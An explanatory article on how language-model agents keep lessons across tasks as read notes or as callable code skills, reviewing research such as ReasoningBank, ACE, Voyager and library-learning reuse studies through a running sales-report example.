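# Executable skill code and declarative notes in the memory of AI agents

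## Facts, written procedures and programs in an agent's memory

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Such an agent can learn from its work without further training of the model, because the software can store text or programs at the end of one task and retrieve them in another. The model reads the stored text and can call the stored programs as it would any other tool. The two forms help an agent and fail in different ways. At first sight, an agent that accumulates its own programs also seems more like a system rewriting itself than an agent that keeps notes does.

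Suppose an agent prepares a company's weekly sales report. On its first Monday it queries the sales database, adds up the orders for each region and sends its manager totals that are a hundred times too large, because the database records amounts in cents. The manager points out the mistake and the agent corrects it. Whether the agent repeats the mistake a week later depends on what its software saved.

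### How an agent carries anything over

A language model generates text based on the text it receives and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Producing an answer does not change the weights. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls language models "stateless", meaning that they keep no information from one call to the next. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

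The software around the model, called its harness, provides continuity between calls. At each step, the harness assembles the model's input, called the context, from standing instructions, the task, a description of the available actions and the record of what has happened so far. It then extracts an action's name and arguments from the model's text reply (a database query for the northern region, for example), runs the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that operate a web browser in this way, clicking links and filling in boxes. The loop for these agents stops when the agent sends the user an answer or reaches a maximum number of steps.

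Within one task, the growing record is often enough memory, but the usual agent resets between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent discards its observations, the tool results it trusted and the sub-goals it abandoned. To keep information across tasks, the harness needs a long-term store, such as a set of files or a database. It writes to the store when something seems worth keeping. In later tasks it retrieves only the items that look relevant and places them in the context, which does not have room for everything that ever happened.

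Sumers and colleagues count retraining the model on its own experience as another way to learn, but they describe storing language as cheaper and quicker than updating a model's parameters. If an agent relies on its store instead, its model stays the same over time.

An agent can look up information that is not part of its memory. Sumers and colleagues distinguish memory from the environment partly by who controls the information. Wikipedia is part of the environment because other people can edit it, while an offline copy that only the agent may write to counts as memory. By that test, the sales database is part of the environment, and the file where the agent keeps its remarks about the database is part of its memory.

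### Declarative and procedural knowledge

Psychologists sorted memory by its content long before language models existed. ACT-R, a theory of human cognition that also runs as a computer simulation, divides knowledge into two kinds. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, represents declarative knowledge, or knowledge of how things are, as small structures called chunks, such as one holding the fact that 3 + 4 = 7. Procedural knowledge, or knowledge of how to do things, consists of production rules, each with a condition and an action. For example, one rule for adding multi-digit numbers applies when the goal is to work on the tens column. It retrieves the chunk with the sum it needs and sets a further goal, such as dealing with a carry. Taatgen and Lee (2003), in *Production Compilation*, call chunks "inert" because one rule has to retrieve a chunk and another has to use it.

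In the theory Anderson (1982) set out in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, instructions for a task start out as declarative knowledge. He argued that a person who meets a new skill at first learns only facts about it, and that general procedures the person already has use those facts to produce behaviour. He watched three high-school students who had just read a textbook page on two-column geometry proofs. The page never spelled out a procedure for the exercises, yet all three managed the first one with some success. Anderson then showed that a set of general problem-solving rules, with the textbook's statements as data, could reproduce important parts of what they did. He compared this to the way an interpreter takes a computer program as its data. What an instruction achieves also depends heavily on the reader. Two of the students made an error the page did not dictate, checking that the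 conclusion of a geometrical rule matched the line they had to justify but never checking that its premise held.

Practice changes the form of the knowledge. In a simulated air traffic control task described by Taatgen and Lee, a participant learns that landing a plane requires attending to an area called Hold Level 1, and that this area is at the bottom left of the screen. Their model first stores both facts as declarative memories. Three general rules then use them by retrieving the next instruction, retrieving the location it mentions, and moving the eyes there. With experience, the model merges the facts and rules into a single rule that moves the eyes to the bottom left whenever there is a plane to land.

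The merged rule is faster because it skips the retrievals, but it is also narrower and can be wrong. The same mechanism can turn one successful landing into a rule that DC-10s land on the short runway, though the task allows this only in some weather and runway conditions. Taatgen and Lee attribute this error to the strategy of copying old successes, not to the merging itself. They also report that Anderson abandoned his earlier version of the mechanism, partly because it learned faulty rules that made the simulation loop endlessly or stop early.

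A language-model agent can store its know-how in either form. Ten written steps for the sales report resemble the landing instructions before practice, and the model plays the role of the all-purpose rules. A program that computes the totals resembles the merged rule. One difference is that the conversion in ACT-R happens gradually with practice, whereas an agent writes its program, perhaps after a single run.

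### Kinds of memory in a language agent

Sumers and colleagues applied this vocabulary to language agents in their CoALA framework. They drew on Soar, another cognitive architecture, which already had the same four kinds of memory. Working memory holds what the agent needs for the current step, and the harness builds each input from part of it. The other three kinds are long-term. Episodic memory records particular experiences, semantic memory holds knowledge about the world and the agent itself, and procedural memory holds knowledge of how to act.

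For the sales agent, the log of that first Monday, including the complaint, is episodic memory. "Amounts are in cents" is semantic, because it holds regardless of which Monday the agent learned it. Ding and colleagues trace this distinction to the psychologist Endel Tulving's work of 1972. They point out that an agent that keeps the fact but loses the episode can no longer tell where the fact came from, which it needs to know when someone challenges the fact.

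Procedural memory is harder to place. Sumers and colleagues find it implicitly in the model's weights and explicitly in the agent's code. The code includes the procedures for carrying out actions and making decisions, so a designer must supply some of it before the agent can run, whereas the episodic and semantic stores can start empty. An agent may add to this code, as the Minecraft-playing agent Voyager does when it saves programs it has written, but Sumers and colleagues consider this riskier than writing to the other two stores. The ten written steps fit this scheme awkwardly because they are know-how but are neither weights nor code in the ordinary sense. However, CoALA treats a change to a prompt template, the standing text around each request to the model, as a change to the agent's code, so the steps could count as code if they were placed in such a template.

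Later papers tie procedural knowledge less closely to code. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines procedural memory as knowledge of how to perform tasks, without tying it to one form of storage. One of its examples is a plain sequence of steps, "search → read → extract → cite". *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) also allows several forms: weights, templates or scripts distilled from experience, and symbolic structures.

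Leung and colleagues favour a graph of goals and their prerequisites. In Minecraft, for example, a diamond axe requires diamonds and sticks, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and so on down to basic operations. When a task arrives, the harness finds the relevant part of the graph, writes it out in ordinary language and puts it in the context. The model therefore receives procedural knowledge as text, although it is stored as a data structure.

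Declarative and procedural memories therefore differ in content, and either kind can take the form of text or code. The ten steps are procedural text. A line of code that sets the number of cents in a dollar to 100 is declarative, because it states a fact and has no effect until another line uses it.

### Read or called

A stored item's effect on an agent depends less on either of those labels than on how the agent uses it. The model reads notes and calls code skills.

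A note, whether it holds a fact or a ten-step procedure, works only through the model's reading of it. The model may follow step four, skip it, misread it or judge that it does not apply this week. A code skill is a stored program, written by the agent, that the agent can call by name in later tasks. The model decides when to call it and with what arguments, and from then on the computer executes the instructions as they stand until the program finishes or fails. After its first Monday the sales agent could store any of these:

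| Stored item | Content | What happens in a later week |
|---|---|---|
| Fact note: "amounts are in cents" | A fact | The model reads the note and must itself remember to divide by 100 |
| Written procedure of ten steps | A procedure | The model reads the steps and carries them out through separate actions |
| Code skill: `weekly_total(region, week)` | A procedure | The model calls the function, which queries the database, adds up the orders and divides by 100 |

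The criterion is how the agent uses a file, so the file's format alone does not determine how to classify it. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues put working programs into an agent's memory without adding them to its actions. The agent often tried to call the programs and failed, because the harness had no such actions to run. The programs were therefore notes, even though they contained code. An agent with a general action for running code could have copied a program from its notes and run the copy, but the model would have had to reproduce the text and might have altered it.

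Ding and colleagues observe that in language agents, a fact, an episode and a skill are often the same kind of text entry with a different tag, whereas Soar's architecture kept its memory types separate. They object that current systems use the same mechanisms to store, retrieve and trust an advisory note and a callable procedure with side effects.

Some designs are hard to classify as either notes or executable code. Leung and colleagues describe a strict version of their goal graph in which the harness checks each action the model proposes against the order of prerequisites and rejects any that comes too early. This graph constrains the agent even if the model ignores the text, but the model never calls it as a program. Huang and colleagues describe packages that bundle instructions with code and other resources.

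### Notation

Wang and colleagues express the distinction in a notation that, slightly simplified, fits on one line. At each step the agent chooses an action *a*:

*a* = π(*c*, *M*, *A*), with *a* ∈ *A*

Here *c* is the task together with the observations and actions so far, *M* is the agent's collection of notes, and *A* is the set of actions it can take in one step. The agent's way of choosing, π, depends on the fixed weights. When the agent learns something new, *d*, storing it as a note adds it to *M*, giving *M* ∪ {*d*}, while storing it as a code skill adds it to *A*, giving *A* ∪ {*d*}.

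In the formula, the agent's choice depends on both *M* and *A*, but the chosen action must also be a member of *A*. A new note can change which action the agent picks, while a new code skill also adds to the actions available. For example, storing `weekly_total` gives the sales agent a single action that returns a region's total, which it did not have before.

The contrast is less sharp in Wang and colleagues' implementation. The harness places both *M* and *A* in the context, so the model does read about its code skills, and it could hardly choose among them otherwise. The skills are also built from primitive actions or earlier skills. One of them searches a shop's website by clicking the search box, typing the query and pressing Enter. The agent could already do this one action at a time, so adding the skill to *A* shortens the process.

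An agent can also put the same lesson in both places. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) describes an agent that draws routines from past tasks on websites and keeps them in memory. In a variant, the harness also wraps each routine in a function, such as `find_place`, and offers it to the model alongside clicking and typing. The sales agent could likewise keep its written procedure in *M* and `weekly_total` in *A*. The procedure might then shrink from ten steps to seven or eight, one of which is to call the function.

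## How a stored note changes what the agent does

The note "amounts are in cents" has no effect on the sales agent until a model reads it again. A model must first pick the lesson out of the record of the first Monday, and the harness must save it and find it a week later. The model that reads the note must then act on it sensibly. *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory systems by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), describes a similar life cycle, from writing an entry to merging or forgetting it. According to the survey, reliable memory requires not only lookup but also ways to decide what to store, when to update it and how to settle conflicts between entries.

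### Early systems

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023), an agent receives feedback after each attempt, which may be only a score or the fact that it failed. A language model turns the feedback into a short written summary, and the harness adds the summary to the context for the next attempt. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the method beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds of learning.

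ExpeL, a 2024 system, produced general guidelines for use across many tasks. *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used ExpeL's method for comparison and printed a sample from a simulated online shop. The agent had to buy sardines in tomato sauce for under 50 dollars, and its context contained 20 pieces of shopping advice. Several repeated that it should check the price, and another, irrelevant to sardines, recommended confirming features such as wireless operation and included batteries. As notes accumulate, the harness therefore needs some way to select relevant ones and remove repetition.

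### ReasoningBank

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a complete memory loop for agents that browse websites or repair software. When a task ends, the model behind the agent reads the record of the attempt and labels it a success or a failure, without access to the correct answer. It then rereads the record and can write up to three notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short passage of content. After a success, the model is prompted to consider why the attempt worked, and after a failure, what went wrong and how to prevent it.

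The prompt specifies lessons that do not depend on a particular website or question. With such a prompt, the sales agent's note would more likely be "check the unit of a money column before reporting totals" than "amounts are in cents". The general note is useful with more databases, but the agent has to find out the unit again each time.

The harness appends new notes to the store and never merges or deletes any. For each new task, it computes an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. By default, it retrieves only the notes from the most similar past task and puts them in the agent's standing instructions. It also adds a sentence saying that the model may use a note when it seems relevant and should discuss at every step whether to use each one.

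Ouyang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a set of web tasks that involve shopping, administration, code hosting and forums. The agent started with an empty store and worked through 684 tasks. Memory raised its success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one task, a user wanted the date of their first purchase. The agent without memory looked only at a table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. The agent with memory had a note that led it to the full order history, where it found the right date.

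In this design, the notes raised average use per task by only 4.3%, from about 50,800 to 53,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Judging attempts and writing notes took about 3,700 tokens, but the agent used fewer tokens on acting because it needed fewer steps.

The agent did best with notes from only one past task. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory and 49.7% with notes from one past task. With notes from two, three and four past tasks, the rate fell to 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra notes introduced conflicts or noise.

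Errors in judging success had little effect on performance. On the shopping tasks, the model's verdicts were right only 72.7% of the time, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar success rates. One likely reason is that general advice can be sound even when the verdict behind it is wrong. For example, checking the full order history is a good idea even if the attempt that suggested it failed. This doesn't apply to notes that record facts, such as the units a database uses, which may be false if the verdict was wrong.

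### Agentic Context Engineering

A store that only grows will eventually contain repeated and outdated entries. Having a model rewrite the whole memory after each task can remove them, but it can also make the agent perform worse. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier system of this kind on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email and a file system. At one point the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent scored 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no memory. Zhang and colleagues call this "context collapse".

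The ACE method keeps the memory as a list of separate entries, called a playbook. Each entry holds one strategy, concept or common mistake, together with an identifier and counters for how often it has helped or harmed. After a task, the model reviews the attempt in one call, marks the entries involved as helpful, harmful or neutral, and draws out lessons. In another call, it writes those lessons as new entries. Ordinary software then adds the entries, updates the counters and removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, so the model never rewrites the whole list.

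Updating the memory entry by entry accounted for much of ACE's benefit. On AppWorld's normal test set, the average of two completion measures was 53.3% without memory and 70.3% with ACE. The average fell to 56.9% when Zhang and colleagues removed the entry-by-entry updates from ACE.

ACE also depends on feedback. Across both AppWorld test sets, an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 42.4% without memory. Its score rose to 59.4% when ACE could consult correct solutions while learning, and to 57.2% when ACE had only signals such as whether the code ran. FiNER, a test in which the model labels items in financial documents, provides no such signals. When ACE learned during that test, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% if it had no correct answers, but rose to 76.7% if it had them.

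Unlike ReasoningBank, ACE puts its whole playbook in the context. In one comparison on AppWorld, this raised the average input per task from about 172,000 to 366,000 tokens. Providers can charge less for text they have recently processed, and Zhang and colleagues found in a test with GPT-5.1 that reusing processed text cut the billed input cost by 82.6%. The model still has to find the relevant entries in a longer text.

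The playbook can include code snippets as well as advice, but these too are notes, which the agent reads and cannot call.

### What the model makes of a note

Because the model reads a note afresh each time, it can apply an old lesson to a situation the note does not mention. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents notes from other kinds of programming work. One note, from competition-style exercises, contained advice to check small fixes with a quick self-contained test. An agent used it while repairing Django, a large framework for building websites, and succeeded at a repair it had failed without notes. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 analyse the tasks that agents had failed without notes but completed with them. It attributed most of the gains to working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it and respecting the required output format,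 and only 5.5% to borrowed algorithms.

Agents also misapplied what they read. One applied a routine for writing files in R to a C++ task, where it did not fit. In another case, the agent used a note that called for rigorous validation to justify a shortcut. Notes about testing sometimes made agents overconfident, so they relied on their own superficial checks and missed part of the specification. When the notes were logs of old commands, an agent could also copy a command that did not work in its new environment.

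The harness could try to prevent such errors by screening notes in advance. Kim and colleagues had a model choose the three most helpful notes from 20 candidates, and in a separate test had it rewrite the retrieved notes for the task. Average success over three benchmarks was 59.8% with selection and 60.8% with rewriting, compared with 63.0% when notes were chosen by embedding alone and 58.4% with no notes. Kim and colleagues suggest that it is hard to predict at the start of a task with many steps which knowledge the agent will need.

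### Failing to act on a correct procedure

A written procedure can be correct and relevant and still not produce the right actions. Zhao and colleagues call this a "text-action disconnect" and offer a form of memory that avoids text. As a model processes its input, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. Zhao and colleagues record these activations during past attempts and find the main direction in which good and bad behaviour differ. They compare successful attempts with failed ones, or the effective steps of a failed attempt with its useless steps. When a similar task arrives, the software shifts the model's activations in that direction:

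*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Steering adds a direction *v*, taken from similar past tasks, to the model's original activation *h*. The coefficient α sets how strongly *v* is applied. Steering does not change the model's weights or add text to the context.

The comparison between steering and written notes used three models with 4 or 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards. The tests were ALFWorld, an online shop, a simulated science laboratory and a grid world called BabyAI. Each score below is the mean of the success rate on ALFWorld and the rewards on the other three tests.

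| Memory | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.60 | 28.14 | 30.63 |
| General guidelines | 28.53 | 29.86 | 31.84 |
| Written procedures | 32.68 | 34.23 | 37.90 |
| Steering | 28.87 | 31.39 | 36.32 |
| Steering and written procedures | 34.47 | 37.60 | 41.89 |

Written procedures beat steering alone on average for every model, so these agents acted on much of what they read. Adding steering to the procedures gained another 1.8 to 4.0 points. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that steering helps the model follow a written plan, but the gain could also come from information about past failures that the steering directions contain and the procedures may lack. On BabyAI, written procedures reduced the reward of both Qwen models, from 18.75 to 14.60 for the smaller one and from 11.74 to 10.40 for the larger. The models may have failed to follow good procedures,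 or the procedures may have been poor.

The direct evidence is a single case from ALFWorld. The agent had to put two CDs in a safe, and its context contained a procedure that started with taking the first object and going to the destination. The agent took one CD and tried to pick up the other before delivering the first. This failed because its hands were full, but the agent wrote that it had the second CD, went to the safe and repeatedly tried to put in a CD it was not holding. An agent with steering and no written procedure also tried to pick up the second CD too early and planned to put both in the safe. But after delivering the first, it went back for the second and completed the task.

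In this case the model had the right steps available but lost track of what it was carrying. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, and their results do not show how often it would happen with larger models.

### When the database changes from cents to dollars

Suppose the company's database switches from cents to dollars and nobody tells the sales agent. The northern region sells goods worth $50,000 in a week. Before the switch, the database would have returned 5,000,000, and the agent would have read its fact note and divided by 100. Now the database returns 50,000, and an agent that follows the note reports $500.

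The model can notice the mistake if something in its context conflicts with the note. Last week's report might show $48,000 for the same region. An individual order might read 49.99, which makes no sense as a number of cents, or the column might have a new name such as `amount_usd`. Any of these gives a capable model good reason to doubt the note and investigate. It may still follow the note, however. Kim and colleagues observed a similar failure in agents when a familiar pattern overrode the details of a new task.

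In other cases the context contains no such clue. The agent may ask the database to add up the orders and divide by 100 in a single query, so that it sees only the result. If the region is new, the agent has no earlier total for comparison. The change from cents to dollars could also come in the middle of a week. Suppose sales are $10,000 on each of five days, and the change comes before the last day and leaves the older records in cents. The report would then show $40,100 instead of $50,000, which would look like an ordinary slow week.

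An unnoticed error can also reinforce the note. A model that reviews the finished task, as in ReasoningBank, would see an orderly report based on a known fact. It might label the task a success and write another note about dividing by 100. A review like the one in ACE might mark the old note as helpful. A complaint from the manager would reveal the error, and the agent could then store "amounts are in dollars".

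The old note might survive this correction. A store that only appends entries would keep both notes, and ReasoningBank shows the model a note's title and content without a date. Retrieval by similarity would hardly favour the newer note, since the task is almost the same every Monday. ACE's software for removing near-duplicates might treat the two notes as the same, because they differ by only one word. Zhang and colleagues mention detecting contradictions and regularly removing outdated entries as possible additions to their method.

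A more detailed note would give the model something to check. The agent could have written that on the first Monday, an order for a $49.99 item appeared in the database as 4999. Each week the model could then compare one order with the price list before dividing by 100. This would require an extra query and a little more text to read.

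## How a stored program changes what the agent does

If the sales agent stores `weekly_total`, the model no longer has to remember to divide by 100. But the agent must first write a correct function, and later find it and call it with the right region and week. An agent that plays a video game was an early demonstration of the whole process.

### Voyager

Minecraft players dig materials out of a landscape of blocks and craft them into tools, which let them dig up better materials. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the game with one standing goal, to discover as many different things as possible. The agent uses GPT-4, which works from text and cannot see the screen.

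The agent sets its own tasks. GPT-4 receives a description of the agent's inventory, health and surroundings, and lists of completed and failed tasks. It then proposes a next task that should not be too hard. In a desert, for example, collecting sand and cactus makes more sense than looking for iron.

GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task out of basic commands such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`. It is prompted to make the function generic because later functions will build on it. The harness runs the function in the game and sends the result back to GPT-4. The result may be a message that the agent cannot make a stick because it needs two more planks, or an error if the code crashes. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft, and after receiving the error message it rewrote the function to craft a wooden axe.

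Code can run without crashing and still fail to complete the task, so a separate call to GPT-4 acts as a critic. It reads the task and the agent's new state, decides whether the agent completed the task and, if not, suggests what to do. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task and may come back to the first one later.

When the critic approves, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the function, and the harness stores the function under the embedding of that description. For each later task, GPT-3.5 suggests a general way to solve it. The harness combines this suggestion with feedback from the game, finds the five functions whose descriptions are closest to the combined text, and puts them in GPT-4's prompt.

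A new function can call the old ones. Crafting a stone shovel takes sticks, sticks take planks, and planks take a log. If the library already has a function that makes sticks from any nearby wood, the shovel function can call it in one line, and so can a function for a pickaxe. Once the critic approves the shovel function, Voyager adds it to the library too. GPT-4 also receives the retrieved functions as text, so it can copy and adapt part of one without calling it, and to that extent the library also works as a set of notes.

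In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items. Wang, Xie and colleagues also tested the agent with parts removed. Without the skill library, the agent kept pace with the full version at first but levelled off later. It needed 29 rounds on average to make iron tools, compared with 21 for the full agent, and never made a diamond tool, which the full agent did in one run out of three. Without the critic, the number of items fell by 73%. The critic also tells the agent when to try again and when to move on, so bad functions in the library account for only part of that drop.

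The library also worked outside the agent that built it. Wang, Xie and colleagues put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and set it four tasks it had not seen before. They gave the same tasks to AutoGPT, with and without Voyager's library. AutoGPT is a popular program that has a model split a goal into smaller goals and work through them. Each cell below gives the number of successes in three attempts, followed by the average number of rounds they took.

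| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1 (39) | 1 (30) | 0 | 2 (30) |
| Voyager without its library | 2 (36) | 3 (30) | 3 (27) | 3 (26) |
| Voyager | 3 (19) | 3 (18) | 3 (21) | 3 (18) |

With access to Voyager's library of stored functions, AutoGPT succeeded in four of 12 attempts, up from none. Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 even without the library, so the functions mainly saved it time.

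These scores are now dated, as they come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and prompts that suited it. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) reran Voyager with the newer GPT-4o, changing the prompts only where necessary. The agent took 19 rounds to make a stone pickaxe instead of 11, and only two of three runs produced an iron one within 30 rounds. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the old prompts were the cause. In a separate set of building tests with screenshots, their critic approved 20 of 50 structures, but two of those, both pyramids, were failures. Such a mistaken approval can add a faulty function to the library.

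### One model writes, another calls

AutoGPT's results suggest that a function can be useful to an agent that did not write it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this to save money in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* by having GPT-4 write functions and the much cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo call them.

GPT-4 starts with three solved problems of one type and writes a Python function that should solve any problem of that type. If the function does not run, GPT-4 reads the error message and tries again. It then turns three more problems into calls to the function and checks the answers. If a check fails, GPT-4 can correct only the call, not the function, so this stage mainly produces examples of correct calls. GPT-3.5 receives the function and these examples. For each new problem, it writes a single call, and the computer runs it to get the answer.

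For puzzles that give clues about the order of five objects, GPT-4 wrote a function that tries every possible order and picks the one that fits. GPT-3.5 then only has to translate the clues into conditions, which is much easier than solving the puzzle.

Cai and colleagues tested the arrangement on 240 problems of each type. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Problem type | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 calling the function | GPT-4 alone |
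|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Closing open brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Chinese remainder problems | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

The weaker model with a function beat the stronger model without one on four of the six problem types. The remaining errors could still come from the function calls. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on the bracket problems when it called the function, which was worse than GPT-3.5. It sometimes closed a few brackets itself while copying the problem into the call, so the function worked on the wrong input.

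GPT-4's written reasoning helped GPT-3.5 far less than its code did. When Cai and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the reasoning instead of the function, it scored 36.8% on ordering objects and 63.2% on tracking them. However, the reasoning worked through particular problems, and a general written procedure might have helped more.

The saving depends on how often a problem type comes up. If a call to GPT-4 costs *C*, a call to GPT-3.5 costs *c*, and making the function takes *k* calls to GPT-4, then solving *n* problems with the function costs *kC* + *nc*, compared with *nC* if GPT-4 solves each one directly. GPT-4 cost more than 15 times as much as GPT-3.5 at the time. With *C* = 15*c*, ten calls to make the function and calls of equal length, the function saves money only if the problem type comes up at least 11 times.

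Writing the function is harder than using it. GPT-3.5 failed in all five attempts to write a usable function for each of three tasks: ordering objects, tracking objects and scheduling meetings. GPT-4 succeeded in three or four of five attempts at each task. GPT-3.5's functions for ordering and tracking objects mostly failed because they were too narrow and might work only on the examples it had seen.

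### Agents that package their own tools

Voyager's functions depend on its own set of Minecraft commands. Later systems package the code they write so that other software can call it too. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting models to tools and data. A program that follows the standard publishes its name, a description and the inputs it expects, and any compatible agent can call it.

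*Alita* (Qiu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) is an agent that starts with a web browser and a few general abilities, and makes other tools when it needs them. Given a question, the model checks whether it lacks a tool. If so, it describes the missing tool and searches the web for open-source software that could help. It then writes a script and a list of the packages the script needs, and the harness installs them in a separate environment and runs the script. Alita stores the script as an MCP tool if the result is as expected, and discards it if the harness cannot get the environment to work. Installing software from the web also exposes an agent to any security flaws in that software.

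On the public questions of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, Alita answered 75.15% correctly on the first attempt. Its better-known score of 87.27% counts a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, as *Autogenesis* (2026) points out in a comparison of agents. Neither score isolates the value of keeping tools, because Alita writes tools for the current question and could benefit from writing code even if it deleted every script afterwards.

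Giving every stored program its own entry in the list of tools has a drawback. *GenericAgent* (2026), from a joint laboratory of Fudan University and a company in Shenzhen, argues that each additional tool gives the model more to read at every step and makes it harder to choose the right one. Its agent works with browsers, terminals and files through a small, fixed set of general tools. After a successful task, the agent condenses the record into a written procedure or executable code. It keeps only a short index of its memory in the context and opens the rest when needed.

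An agent with terminal access can run a stored script without a separate tool for it. The list of actions *A* in *a* = π(*c*, *M*, *A*) therefore stays short as the number of programs the agent can run grows. The model must first find the script through the index, but it does not have to retype it.

### What a function call replaces

Suppose the sales agent writes a larger function, `weekly_report(week)`, that carries out all ten steps of its written procedure and calls `weekly_total` for each region. Without the function, the model chooses and carries out ten actions, with ten chances to skip a step or mistype a date. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

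0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

This somewhat overstates how often a capable model would fail, since it may notice a mistake and fix it. At this rate, about nine reports in 50 would contain an error. A correct function eliminates errors in carrying out the steps, so the model only has to call it for the right week. If the model does that correctly 98% of the time, about one report in 50 will be wrong.

The agent may have written a faulty function, however. If the function is correct with probability *r*, the average success rate is 0.98*r*, which beats 82% as long as *r* is above about 83%. With *r* = 0.9 the average is 88%. When the model does the steps itself, its errors are scattered over the year and most reports are fine. With a stored function, nearly every report is good if the function is correct, but if it is faulty, every report may be bad until someone notices.

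An error in a stored program is easier to track down because it repeats. The computer executes the same instructions every time, so a programmer or the agent can rerun `weekly_report` on the same data, see the same wrong total and look for the line that causes it. A model that skips step four once may not skip it again when someone tries to reproduce the error. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about robots in *When the World Is the Test Suite*: a program can outlast the attempt that produced it, so an agent can run it again from another starting position or compare it with an earlier version.

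Calling a function also keeps the intermediate results out of the context. The model does not read hundreds of orders, which saves tokens and reduces distraction, but also means it won't notice if one looks odd.

When functions call other functions, an error in one can affect all those that depend on it. If `weekly_report` and a forecast for the next quarter both call `weekly_total`, a bug in `weekly_total` makes both wrong until the agent fixes that one function. Each new layer also lets the model run more steps without reading them. It may call `weekly_report`, for example, without ever reading the code that adds up the orders.

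### How often agents reuse their functions

All of this matters only if the agent calls its stored functions again. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, counted how often two systems for mathematics reused their functions and found that they almost never did.

One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes proofs that a program called Isabelle checks. Its library consists of lemmas, small proven statements that a later proof can use much as a program calls a function. Over four sets of problems, LEGO-Prover accumulated more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts for the final, successful attempts, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. Under a looser count that matched lemmas by name alone, six occurred in two solutions and none in three.

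The other system, TroVE, writes Python functions to answer questions from MATH, a large collection of competition problems. Its final libraries contained 15 functions, but it reused only two of them in correct solutions, a total of three times in 3,201 questions. One tests whether a number is prime, and the other tests whether it is a perfect square.

The papers on LEGO-Prover and TroVE had reported better results than earlier methods, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues disabled reuse to test whether the libraries caused the gains. When they gave each problem in LEGO-Prover its own store, the system solved only one problem fewer in a test on 12 problems. TroVE did better without its library on three of the four subjects tested. The researchers attribute the gains to repeated attempts instead. LEGO-Prover retries lemmas it failed to prove, and TroVE writes 15 programs for each question and takes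 the most common answer.

In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) repeated the analysis of LEGO-Prover with newer models. The models could use lemmas that the harness supplied, and 13 of GPT-4o mini's 189 successful proofs contained one verbatim. But no model used the same lemma verbatim in more than one successful proof. The researchers also looked for looser reuse, in which a model adapts an old lemma, and found it no more often for lemmas the models had seen than for lemmas they had not.

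LEGO-Prover's apparent advantage comes mostly from extra computation. GPT-4o, given 50 attempts at each problem in a fifth of the test, solved 29.3% with LEGO-Prover and 23.1% with a simpler method that has no library. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. With equal computation, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8%, practically the same as the simpler method. With GPT-4o mini on the full test, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% and the simpler method solved 35.9%.

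These counts are damaging for the two systems, but they don't settle the matter for agents in general. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest that the problems may have offered little to reuse. After reading through MATH, they suspected that its questions are too varied and that standard Python libraries already contain what the questions share. For example, an agent gains little by storing its own test for prime numbers, because Python users can already install one.

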